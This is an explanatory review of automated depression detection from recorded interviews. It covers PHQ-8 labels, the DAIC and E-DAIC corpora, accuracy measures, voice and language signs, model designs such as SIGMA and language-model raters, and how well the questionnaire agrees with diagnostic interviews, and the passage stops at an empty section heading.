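# Detecting depression from speech and text in interviews: validity, PHQ-8 labels and the risks of misclassification

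## Depression screening, the PHQ-8 and the recorded interviews

Automated depression detection uses software to estimate from a recorded interview whether the speaker is depressed. Some systems analyze the sound of the voice, some a transcript of the words, and many both. Developers train them on recordings that already have an answer, called a *label*, and test them on others they held back. In most published work, the label is the speaker's own score on the PHQ-8, a version of the Patient Health Questionnaire with eight questions about symptoms, rather than a clinician's judgment. Many of the recordings come from one American project, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC). *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of language-based systems in which 73 of 131 performance estimates used DAIC or a data set derived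 from it. Much of the evidence therefore depends on a few hundred interviews and one questionnaire.

The case for automating depression screening starts with how many people go without help. *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), a statement from the USPSTF, the panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, reports that 7.8% of US adults, or 19.4 million people, had a major depressive episode in 2019. It estimates that half of patients with major depression go unidentified, and only 35% of adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset.

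### Diagnosis and screening

Clinicians diagnose major depression using formal criteria from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR. UpToDate reprints them in *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024). The person must have had at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and these must be a change from how they were before. The nine symptoms are depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a marked change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowing that other people can observe, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble thinking or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. At least one of the person's symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure.

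A diagnosis of depression requires more than a count of symptoms. The symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or something else important. They must not be due to a drug or another medical condition, or be better explained by a psychotic disorder. The person must also have no history of mania, which would point to bipolar disorder. Someone whose partner has just died, or who has just gone bankrupt, may sleep badly, eat little and feel intensely sad, and a clinician has to judge from that person's history and culture whether a depressive episode is present as well. Clinicians also rely on observation, since tearfulness that others notice counts towards depressed mood even if the patient does not report feeling sad. In research, a trained interviewer usually collects all this in a *diagnostic interview*, working through the criteria with the person. This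 interview is the standard against which researchers judge quicker methods.

Screening identifies which people with no diagnosis or recognised signs of depression a clinician should assess. The USPSTF recommends it for all adults, provided that every positive result leads to a further assessment to confirm or reject the diagnosis, determine how severe the symptoms are and check for other psychological problems. A system trained on screening results could at best reproduce those results, and someone would still have to do the assessment.

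### What the PHQ-8 measures

Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams, Kurt Kroenke and colleagues developed the PHQ questionnaires from an early 1990s instrument in which patients filled in a page and a clinician then asked set follow-up questions. According to *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, the follow-up took five or six minutes for patients without a disorder and eleven or twelve for those with one. Busy clinics could not spare the time, so the developers made a version that patients complete alone and tested it on 6,000 of them.

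On the PHQ-8, people report how often over the past two weeks each of these problems has bothered them:

1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
2. feeling down, depressed or hopeless
3. trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much
4. tiredness or lack of energy
5. poor appetite or overeating
6. feeling bad about themselves, or like a failure
7. trouble concentrating
8. moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless

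Each of the eight PHQ-8 items is scored 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" and 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 24. Mild symptoms start at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen, which the benchmark data sets convert to the yes/no label "depressed".

People can score 10 with quite different patterns of symptoms. Someone who has five of the symptoms on more than half the days, and no others, scores 10 and looks a lot like the person the formal criteria describe. Someone who has only two symptoms on more than half the days and the other six on several days also scores 10. The developers offer a stricter scoring rule, which requires five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest, but the benchmarks use the total. Even the stricter rule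 yields only a provisional diagnosis. In the manual's worked example, a 43-year-old woman who complains of a month's fatigue scores 16 on the nine-question form and meets the rule, but her doctor diagnoses major depression only after asking about past mania, physical illness, medication and bereavement. At a threshold of 10, the questionnaire agrees fairly well, but not perfectly, with diagnostic interviews.

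The label also leaves out impairment. The full form ends with a question about how hard the problems have made it to work, run a home or get along with people. The answer does not count towards the score, although a diagnosis requires distress or impairment.

The PHQ-8 is the older PHQ-9 without its ninth question, on thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016), who prepared the DAIC recordings for a research competition, give "ethical reasons" for the omission in *AVEC 2016*. A survey of patients with HIV, reported in *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*, left the question out because some interviewers had no training in mental health care. Omitting it makes little difference to scores, since few people in the general population report active thoughts of self-harm. But the PHQ-8 label includes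 no answer about suicidal thoughts, so a system could predict scores perfectly and still miss those thoughts.

In a 2006 telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States, 8.6% screened positive on the PHQ-8, meaning they scored 10 or more (Kroenke, Strine and colleagues, 2009, *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population*).

### The interviews with Ellie

*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of interviews designed to support the diagnosis of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The larger aim was a computer agent that could conduct such interviews and detect signs of mental illness in what people said and how they behaved, and the recordings were collected partly to help build it.

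*SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that introduces a scoring system of that name, reports that the project recruited American adults from the general public and from veterans, not from clinics, through online advertisements and flyers, and did not select them by diagnosis. Shortly before the interview, each person filled in the PHQ-8 and a checklist of post-traumatic stress symptoms, so the label reflects how participants rated their own sleep, mood and energy at that time.

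The interviewer was Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. In the first widely shared set of interviews, a person in another room controlled her. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" study, which gives the set its name, DAIC-WOZ. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, count 191 fixed prompts that the operator could use: general questions on subjects such as lifestyle and sleep, neutral acknowledgements, sympathetic replies to good or bad news, expressions of surprise, and requests to say more. The fixed prompts keep the interviewer much the same from one session to the next, but they also gave models a way to tell depressed and non-depressed participants apart from Ellie's lines alone.

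DAIC-WOZ holds 189 interviews, one per person, and about 30% of participants screened positive, more than three times the rate in the telephone survey. Its distributors divide it into 107 people for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. Developers fit a model on the training group, use the development group to choose between versions, and are supposed to use the test group only at the end.

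The extended set, E-DAIC, has 275 people and a little over 73 hours of recordings, or about 16 minutes each. Its official split is 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. In the added interviews, Ellie ran without an operator, on software that interpreted the participant's behaviour and chose the reply. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) introduced this split for a later round of the same competition. The training and development groups mix operated and autonomous sessions, while the test group has only autonomous ones, to show how the absence of a human operator affected the estimates. That was a sensible question for a competition, but it means that a score on the E-DAIC test set reflects both new people and a change of interviewer, and the two effects can't be separated.

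Ringeval and colleagues also tried to balance the three groups by age, gender and PHQ-8 score, but the balance is imperfect. Tang and colleagues count 21 positive screens among the 56 test participants and 15 among the 56 in the development group, and the test scores are higher and more spread out. With 21 positives in the test group, each one that a system finds or misses changes its sensitivity, the share of positives it finds, by nearly five percentage points.

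DAIC-WOZ comes with manual transcripts of both speakers, while E-DAIC comes with automatic transcripts that should contain only the participant's speech. However, when Tang and colleagues separated the voices in E-DAIC with software, they attributed a median of 8% of the turns in a session to the interviewer, and as much as 37% in one session. The share was higher in the test group than in the other two groups. Both sets provide measurements of the face, gaze and head instead of the raw video. Watawana and colleagues also found several people in E-DAIC whose yes/no label contradicted their PHQ-8 score, and corrected the labels.

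### Interview sets in Italian and Chinese

Researchers who want to test a system on different people usually use four smaller collections. One of them, ANDROIDS, contains recordings of 116 native Italian speakers, 64 with depression and 52 without. Speaking into laptop microphones, they read a short story aloud and answered an interviewer who said as little as possible. The two groups are matched in age, gender and education. Clinicians assigned the labels using the DSM-5 criteria, so they are clinical diagnoses, unlike the labels in DAIC.

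The other three datasets are Chinese. CMDC consists of semi-structured interviews meant for preliminary screening, and MODMA, from Lanzhou University, combines several kinds of recording. Both compare depressed patients with healthy volunteers. PDCH contains clinical consultations with scores on the HAMD-17, a seventeen-item scale that a clinician fills in after talking to the patient. The scale has no single cutoff for depression. Ishikawa and Duke use three, at scores of 8, 17 and 24, so the same patient can count as depressed under one and not under another. E-DAIC and PDCH differ in language, interview style and the definition of "depressed", and any of these differences could explain why a system trained on E-DAIC does badly on PDCH.

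### Measures of accuracy

Most reported measures come from one small table. For example, in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a system might flag 25 of the 100 as depressed.

| | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | PHQ-8 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| System clears | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 18 of 30, or 0.60. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 63 of 70, or 0.90. These figures are close to the 0.59 and 0.90 that Tang and colleagues report for SIGMA on the E-DAIC test set. "The condition" here means a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. Calculating sensitivity to major depression itself would require a table with diagnoses along the top, and the result could be higher or lower.

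*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.50 here. A perfect test has a J of 1, and a test that flags everyone, no one, or people at random has a J of about 0. Researchers often choose the threshold where J is highest.

*Positive predictive value* is the probability that a flag is correct. In the table it is 18 of 25, or 0.72. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Among 1,000 people from the telephone survey, 86 would score 10 or more. The same system would correctly flag about 52 of them and wrongly flag about 91 of the other 914, so only 36% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, which they may well not.

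Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 81% in the table, but a system that classed everybody as not depressed would still get 70%. *Macro-F1* separates the two systems more clearly. The F1 score of a group is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of people the system puts in the group who belong there and the share of people who belong there that the system finds. It is 2 × 18 / (2 × 18 + 7 + 12), or 0.65, for the depressed group and 0.87 for everyone else. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.76. The system that classes everybody as not depressed scores 0 on the depressed group and 0.82 on the rest, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. Some papers report only the F1 of the depressed group, so the same results can appear as 0.65 in one paper and 0.76 in another.

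All of these measures depend on the system's threshold, but the *AUC* (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 30 positives and 70 negatives there are 2,100 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.89 means the system orders about 1,870 of them correctly. SIGMA has an AUC of 0.89 but still misses about four in ten of the people it should flag. Its estimates cluster towards the middle of the scale. People whose true scores lie between 10 and 19 get estimates more than two points too low on average, so many of them fall below the threshold even though the system ranks them above most of the others. A lower threshold should catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Tang and colleagues tried choosing one using the development group, but it did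 not help.

Other systems estimate the PHQ-8 total instead of giving a yes or no. Their *mean absolute error* is the average distance in points between the estimate and the true score. If the true score is 14 and the estimate is 9, the error is 5. Valstar and colleagues calculated that ignoring the recordings and giving every DAIC-WOZ participant the average score of 6.67 produces a mean absolute error of 4.74 on the training and development groups. An error of 4 points on the 24-point scale is therefore only a modest improvement over ignoring the recordings. Many papers also report the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives more weight to large misses.

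*R²* compares a system's squared errors with those from always guessing the average true score. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true scores from their average. Perfect estimates give 1, guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number. SIGMA's root mean square error on the test set is 4.13 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 6.4, which gives an *R²* of roughly 0.58. Competition organisers have tended to prefer the concordance correlation coefficient, which lowers the ordinary correlation between estimates and true scores when the estimates are too high or too low overall, or spread too widely or too narrowly. SIGMA's concordance correlation coefficient is 0.76.

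## How a system turns an interview into a depression score

A system that scores depression from an interview relies on depression changing how people speak, what they speak about, or both. There is a physical theory of how depression changes the voice and a psychological theory of how it changes the words people use. In two of the most recent systems, however, the sound of the voice adds little or no accuracy beyond what the words and the timing of the conversation provide.

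### Signs in the voice

Speech takes fine muscular control, so a condition that slows movement should also slow speech. *Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression* gives the usual explanation, in which depression alters muscle tension and breathing. Tension in the vocal tract restricts the movements that shape sounds, which blurs articulation, narrows pitch range, slows speech and adds hesitations. Psychomotor retardation, the slowing of thought and movement that is one of the nine diagnostic symptoms of depression, may flatten pitch further by disturbing the muscles of the larynx. The paper also notes that some studies found no significant link between depression and pitch.

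Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*. They list how many studies examined each sign and which way it usually changed.

| Sign | Studies | Usual direction in depression |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 47 | lower on average, or less varied |
| Loudness | 38 | quieter |
| Pauses | 27 | longer or more frequent |
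| Voice quality | 27 | mixed, often less clear or less steady |
| Amount of speech | 23 | less |
| Rhythm and intonation | 21 | flatter |
| Speech rate | 19 | slower |
| Time taken to respond | 4 | longer |

The counts show how often researchers looked for a sign, not how often they found it, and the review did not pool effect sizes. Half of the studies had 104 participants or fewer. Most of the 68 studies assessed people only once, often comparing patients with healthy volunteers, and many did not account for medication, which could affect speech. Only two tested their findings on an independent set of people.

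Recording the same people repeatedly gives a cleaner test, because age, accent and anatomy stay the same. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* is a pilot study of patients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy. When their depression was less severe, they paused for less time and spoke faster, as the theory predicts, but their pitch varied less, contrary to the usual finding. Uy and colleagues also describe a randomized treatment trial in which pauses and timing tracked the response to treatment. But they report that models built on repeated recordings of this kind did little better than chance on patients outside the training data. Slowed speech may be informative when a patient's usual speech is known, but a first-time screen has no earlier recording for comparison.

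Some signs are also more dependable than others. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, recorded 64 patients with major depression and 71 healthy people at university hospitals in Aachen and Oldenburg, Germany. Each person told one happy and one unhappy story from their life. The length of pauses and the length of speech between them were related to depression at both sites. Fine irregularities in the voice were less consistent. In the unhappy stories, patients had higher values than healthy people in Aachen but lower values in Oldenburg.

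Menne and colleagues attribute the reversal to recording conditions. The two hospitals used different makes of tablet, and the distance from the speaker's mouth to the microphone varied. But about two thirds of the patients in Aachen were taking antidepressants, compared with roughly a quarter in Oldenburg, so recording conditions may not be the whole explanation. A model trained on the Aachen recordings reached an AUC of only 0.63 in Oldenburg.

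### Signs in the words

According to the cognitive models of depression summarized in *My Sadness*, people with depression focus more on themselves and are biased towards negative information. In speech, the self-focus should appear as more use of "I", "me" and "my", and the bias as more negative words.

The link between "I" words and depression is consistent but weak. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an average of 0.13. Pronoun use therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression scores (0.13 squared). The link may not be specific to depression either. *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language* (Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues, 2019) analyzed data from 4,754 people in six laboratories and concluded that "I" words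 mostly reflect a general proneness to distress.

The link between "I" words and depression also depends on what people are talking about. *Me, myself, and I* reports that people who used more "I" words had more symptoms when they were recalling bad memories, but not when they were recalling good ones. This pattern appeared in patients with anorexia and in people without depression, but not in two samples of depressed patients. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no association between "I" words and severity among Korean patients, and one likely reason is that Korean speakers often leave the pronoun out. When these patients were more depressed, they did use more words for negative emotion, death and health, and fewer for positive emotion.

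The clearest verbal sign of depression is a direct report of a symptom. When Ellie asks about sleep, someone who sleeps badly may well tell her. A system that picks this up is collecting the answer to a PHQ-8 question in another form. That can be useful, but it differs from detecting a sign the speaker is unaware of, and it works only if the person is willing to talk about the problem.

### Recording, speakers and transcript

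The system starts with a sound file, typically 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. If two people are talking, software must first work out who spoke when, a step called *diarization*. It cuts the recording into turns and groups the turns that seem to come from the same voice. Tang and colleagues treat whoever spoke for longest as the participant. This usually works with Ellie, whose lines are short, but it can fail when speakers overlap or an interviewer talks a lot. Nobody checked the assignments by hand.

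Speech recognition software, or a human typist, then produces a transcript with a start and end time for each utterance. Later steps use these times to find the matching sound, so errors in them matter. In 83 of the 275 E-DAIC transcripts, the last line carried the start time of the whole session, so the system would have treated the entire interview as one utterance. Tang and colleagues corrected this with an estimate based on the number of words. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) excluded ten DAIC-WOZ interviews with known faults, such as a transcript out of step with the audio.

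### Measuring the sound

The older way to describe a voice is to compute quantities that phoneticians have defined in advance. The simplest are timing measures, such as pauses, which Menne and colleagues defined as silences of at least a tenth of a second. Others describe the vibration of the vocal folds, the resonance of the throat and mouth, and the balance of high and low frequencies.

*Pitch* depends on how many times per second the vocal folds open and close. Software estimates this rate throughout the recording and summarizes it, for example by its average and its spread. Speech with a small spread sounds monotonous.

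*Jitter* is the variation in length between successive cycles. If three cycles in a row last 5.00, 5.05 and 4.95 milliseconds, the differences between neighboring cycles are 0.05 and 0.10 milliseconds, which average 0.075. Dividing by the average cycle length of 5 milliseconds gives a jitter of 1.5%. *Shimmer* is calculated the same way from the strength of each cycle. High jitter makes a voice sound shaky, and high shimmer makes it sound hoarse or crackly. Both depend on tiny differences, so a change of microphone could distort them.

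*Spectral measures* describe how the energy of the sound is spread across frequencies. One measure compares the energy below 1,000 cycles per second with the energy between 1,000 and 5,000, which roughly tracks how bright or muffled a voice sounds. The most common measures are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Software computes them by dividing a short slice of sound into frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing, taking the logarithm of the energy in each band, and compressing the result into a dozen or so numbers. MFCCs capture the texture of a voice well, but a single coefficient has no everyday meaning. Uy and colleagues found no consistent direction of change in MFCCs with depression.

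### Learned representations of speech and text

In newer systems, a neural network learns its own way to describe sound. One widely used network, wav2vec 2.0, learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech. It converts the sound into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, one for about every 20 milliseconds. During training, parts of the sequence are hidden, and the network has to tell the correct content for each gap from wrong alternatives taken from the same recording. To do this well, it has to learn regularities of speech, including sounds, rhythm and characteristics of the speaker. None of this training involves depression, so developers add a small classifier and train it on the labelled interviews, sometimes adjusting the large network as well.

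Text encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words in text. They turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, so "down" in "I feel down" gets a different vector from "down" in "I sat down". A classifier can then learn which vectors go with high PHQ-8 scores, without a list of negative words.

These systems are hard to train because there are few interviews to learn from. Kang and colleagues kept both of their large networks fixed and trained only a voice classifier, which they call deliberately tiny. It still had about half a million adjustable values, or nearly 5,000 for each of the 102 people in the training group. A model that flexible can fit accidental features of those people as easily as signs of depression.

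### From many segments to one decision

Most of these networks can't process a whole interview at once, so systems split it into chunks. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) uses 30-second chunks that overlap by half, so a 16-minute recording gives 63 chunks. A wav2vec 2.0 model classifies each chunk as depressed or not, and the person's result is the average of the 63 outputs.

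During training, each chunk gets the whole person's label. Half a minute about a favorite holiday counts as "depressed" if the speaker scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, even if nothing in it reflects their mood. Averaging across chunks evens out some of this noise, but it also reduces the influence of a short, informative passage. *Attention pooling* instead lets the model learn how much weight to give each chunk, but the model then has more values to learn from the same few people.

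Segment size also affects the result. Kang and colleagues divided the participant's speech either into single utterances or into whole answers to Ellie's questions. With the same voice classifier, macro-F1 on the test group was 0.545 for utterances and 0.333 for whole answers. They suggest that averaging over a long answer removes the brief variations in the voice that the classifier needs.

The last step is to apply a threshold. A system that estimates the PHQ-8 total can use the questionnaire's own cutoff of 10. One that produces a number between 0 and 1 needs a different cutoff, and 0.5 is often a poor choice. Kang and colleagues' voice classifier did best on the development group with a cutoff of 0.65. On the test group, that cutoff gave a macro-F1 of 0.545, while 0.5 would have given 0.399 from the same scores. A single score also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *EviDep*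 (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for sound and video that estimates its own uncertainty along with the score. Higher uncertainty tended to go with larger errors.

### Language models as raters

A large language model can rate an interview without training on depression labels. The developer gives it the transcript and asks it to fill in the PHQ-8. Lin (2026) did this with 11 openly available models in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, running them on a local computer because the licence for the recordings required it.

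Each prompt contains the transcript, an instruction, the four possible answers and one of the eight PHQ-8 items. The software then starts the model's reply with "Answer:" and stops there. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the software can look up the probabilities of "0", "1", "2" and "3" without letting the model write anything. It divides each by their sum, so that the four add up to 1. If *p*ₖ is the resulting probability of answer *k*, the expected score for the item is

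0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃

or, more briefly, the sum of *k* × *p*ₖ. Adding the expected scores for the eight items gives the estimated PHQ-8 total.

Suppose an invented participant tells Ellie, "I'm usually awake by three, and then I just lie there." For the sleep item, the model assigns probabilities of 0.04 to "0", 0.16 to "1", 0.40 to "2" and 0.20 to "3". The remaining 0.20 goes to other continuations, such as the beginning of a sentence. Dividing the four probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.25. The expected score is 0 + 0.20 + 1.00 + 0.75, or 1.95.

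A simpler rule takes the most likely answer, which for the sleep item is 2, close to the expected score of 1.95. The two rules can differ more over the whole questionnaire. If the model gives "not at all" a probability of 0.60 on another item, and the other answers 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, that item adds 0 to the total by most likely answer and 0.65 by expected score. If the remaining six items add up to 7 by most likely answers and 7.55 by expected scores, the participant's total is 9 under the first rule and 10.15 under the second, and only the second total reaches the cutoff of 10 for a positive screen.

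The value 0.50 for "more than half the days" is the probability that the model would continue this text with that answer. It does not mean that half of the people who talk like this participant would choose that answer on the questionnaire. Estimating that proportion requires comparing the model's scores with real answers and correcting the scores.

Interviews also leave gaps. The participant said "usually", which does not translate neatly into a number of days, and Ellie may never have asked about appetite. A developer has to decide how the model should handle these gaps. Under one of Lin's instructions, the model must rate as absent any symptom the participant did not discuss, while under another it must use every cue, including tone, word choice and avoidance. Changing the wording of the instructions changes who screens positive.

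In *HiMA-MDD*, Chen and Peng (2026) split the job among several instances of a language model, called agents. Ordinary software first pairs each of Ellie's questions with the reply. One agent decides which PHQ-8 items each exchange bears on. Four others then score the items in separate groups: mood and interest, bodily symptoms, self-worth, and concentration and movement. Another agent checks the eight scores for gaps or contradictions and can send an item back once. The system records the passages and reasons behind each score, so a clinician could look up why sleep received a 2. In the full version, a separate statistical model fitted to the true PHQ-8 answers then adjusts the scores, so the final number may differ from the one the recorded reasons support.

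### Combining voice, words and timing

Systems that use more than one source of information have to combine, or *fuse*, them. In *early fusion*, developers join the measurements from every source into one list and train a single model on it. In *late fusion*, they train a separate model for each source and combine the scores. Late fusion prevents a source with few measurements from being outweighed by one with thousands.

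Kang and colleagues used it to compare three sources in DAIC-WOZ. The first was the participant's voice, described by a network similar to wav2vec 2.0. The second was the participant's words, encoded by RoBERTa. The third was the timing of the conversation, in 24 measurements such as the length of each turn, the silence within it and the delay before an answer. They took these measurements unchanged from earlier research on detecting lies. Each source produced a probability of depression, and the combined score was

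*w*₁ × voice + *w*₂ × text + *w*₃ × timing

where the three weights are zero or more and add up to 1. They tried every set of weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the set that did best on the development group. The result was 0.0 for voice, 0.3 for text and 0.7 for timing.

Suppose a participant gets 0.9 from the voice model, 0.3 from the text model and 0.4 from the timing model. With weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, the combined score is 0.37. With equal weights, it is 0.53. At a cutoff of 0.5, this person would screen positive with equal weights but not with the first set.

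| Kang and colleagues' detectors | Macro-F1, development group | Macro-F1, test group |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 0.673 | 0.545 |
| Text only | 0.690 | 0.631 |
| Timing only | 0.746 | 0.631 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.710 | 0.545 |
| All three, chosen weights | 0.804 | 0.669 |

The development group had 33 people, 12 of them with positive screens. Kang and colleagues tried 66 sets of weights, in steps of 0.1, and 19 cutoffs, which makes more than 1,200 combinations. The best of so many is bound to score well on 33 people, and the score fell from 0.804 on that group to 0.669 on the 45 people in the test group. The plausible range for the test score is 0.51 to 0.81. The combined system changed two of the 45 decisions made from timing alone, correcting both.

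The weight of 0.0 for voice comes from one classifier on one small set of people, so it does not establish that voices carry no information. The 0.7 for timing also needs caution, because some of the 24 measurements describe Ellie's turns, which the operator controlled. If operators responded differently to people who seemed low, the timing model could have learned from the operators' judgment. Kang and colleagues raise this possibility and propose repeating the test with only the participant's side of the conversation.

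Weber and colleagues reached a very different result on the same corpus. Their sound model had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Their text model had 0.60, and a third model, which used a table of acoustic and word measurements, had 0.57. A weighted average of all three had 0.88. Combining weak scores can help when they make different mistakes, but this gain is very large for such weak models, and they did not test the system on people from another data set. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that the voice becomes useful when combined with other sources.

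### SIGMA, a current design

SIGMA, Tang and colleagues' system for E-DAIC, combines most of these steps. Tang and colleagues removed its four main components one at a time, retrained the system and compared the results to find out what each component contributes.

The first component is the speaker separation described above, which leaves only the participant's words and audio. Putting the interviewer's turns back lowered the concordance correlation, SIGMA's main measure of agreement with the true PHQ-8 totals, by 0.03 to 0.09, depending on which sources the system used. This was the largest drop from any change tested in SIGMA.

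The second component combines text, sound and video while the system is still processing them. For each utterance, the system computes one vector for each source. *Cross-attention* then lets one source determine which parts of another to emphasize, so a hesitant tone could in principle change the weight of a reassuring answer. In practice, this made no measurable difference. The trained system gave every utterance the same weight, in effect averaging them.

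The third component produces the answers to the eight PHQ-8 items. It first reduces the interview to an overall severity, θ, and then calculates the probability that the person scores at least *k* on item *i* as

P(score ≥ *k*) = σ(*a*ᵢ × θ − *b*ᵢₖ)

Here σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The value *a*ᵢ sets how sharply the item responds to severity, and each item's three *b* values set how severe the depression must be to reach a score of 1, 2 or 3. In the full system, θ and *a*ᵢ can each have several parts. When θ is 0, the fitted probability of scoring at least 1 is about 0.71 on sleep but only 0.29 on slowed or restless movement. The system subtracts neighboring probabilities to get the chance of each exact score, then computes the expected scores and adds them up, as in the sleep example. Replacing this component with eight unrelated classifiers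 lowered the concordance correlation by 0.02 to 0.03.

The fourth component trains one model on all eight items instead of a separate model for each. This improved the scores for individual symptoms but hardly affected the total. Training penalizes an error of three steps three times as much as an error of one step, and it gives more weight to errors on rare answers.

The complete system had a concordance correlation of 0.76 and a mean absolute error of 3.3 points on the test group. The best earlier results that Tang and colleagues found were a correlation of 0.68 and an error of 3.76 points, from two different systems. But the transcript alone gave a correlation of 0.75, while sound alone and video alone gave almost none (0.002 and 0.016). When Tang and colleagues swapped the sound recordings among participants, so that each person's words went with someone else's voice, none of the predictions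 changed. Swapping the transcripts changed more than 80% of them. The system relies on the transcript partly because its training starts from the finished text model and keeps that part fixed.

Earlier papers had reported some success with sound or video alone on these interviews, and Tang and colleagues identify one possible reason. Software often pads short interviews with zeros to make them all the same length. Unless the developer sets the network to ignore the padding, the network can learn how long each interview was, and length is weakly related to the PHQ-8 score in E-DAIC. When Tang and colleagues let their sound-only and video-only models process the padding, the concordance correlation rose from almost zero to about 0.2.

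SIGMA averages its sound measurements over whole utterances, so it may miss the rapid changes that the theory of vocal signs predicts. A network trained directly on the sound might do better. The system responds most strongly to feelings of failure and low mood, which people put into words, and least strongly to slowed or restless movement, which a clinician would normally see.

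## Questionnaire studies: what a PHQ-8 label establishes

An accurate SIGMA estimate of a PHQ-8 total reproduces what a person reported about the past two weeks. How well it indicates major depression depends on how closely the questionnaire agrees with a diagnostic interview. Researchers have tested this agreement on tens of thousands of people, so they know the label's weaknesses far better than those of the systems trained on it.

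### Agreement with diagnostic interviews

The largest test is *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), which used the individual records of 44,503 adults from 100 studies. All had filled in the PHQ-9 within two weeks of a diagnostic interview, and about 10% had major depression. The analysis excluded anyone recruited in a psychiatric clinic or because of known symptoms. The results at a threshold of 10 depended on the type of interview.

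| Type of interview | Studies | Sensitivity of the PHQ-9 | Specificity of the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured | 47 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fully structured | 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| MINI, a brief fully structured interview | 33 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

A semi-structured interview needs a trained clinician, who can rephrase questions, probe and use judgment. In a fully structured interview, an interviewer without clinical training reads out a script. Negeri and colleagues take the first row, for semi-structured interviews, as their main result because that format is closest to an ordinary clinical assessment. Scripted interviews lead to a diagnosis of depression in a substantial number of people who a clinician would judge do not meet the criteria. When those people score below 10 on the PHQ-9, they look like cases it missed, so part of its lower sensitivity in the other two rows is due to errors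 in the interviews.

On the PHQ-9, a threshold of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity against semi-structured interviews. A threshold of 8 detects 92% of people with major depression but correctly rules it out in only 74% of those without it. At 14, the figures are 61% and 94%. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the highest sum, because the right balance depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms in a particular clinic. Training a system on a benchmark with yes/no labels set at 10 builds that choice of threshold into the system.

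All of these figures are for the nine-question PHQ-9, but they are almost the same for the PHQ-8. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in 16,742 people from 54 studies. The total scores correlated at 0.996. Against semi-structured interviews, at a threshold of 10, the PHQ-8's sensitivity was 0.02 lower than the PHQ-9's and its specificity was 0.01 higher.

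These accuracy estimates carry over less well from one group of people to another. Negeri and colleagues found that accuracy differed a good deal between studies, more than the narrow confidence intervals around the averages suggest. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* reports one of the low results, from 676 South African primary care patients with chronic illnesses. At a threshold of 10, the PHQ-9 found only 42% of those with major depression and correctly classified 97% of those without it. The depressed patients scored 9.4 on average, just below that threshold. A threshold of 5 would have found 81% of them. A speech system trained on PHQ labels from these clinics, with a threshold of 10, would learn to miss most depressed patients.

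### Why positive screens outnumber diagnoses

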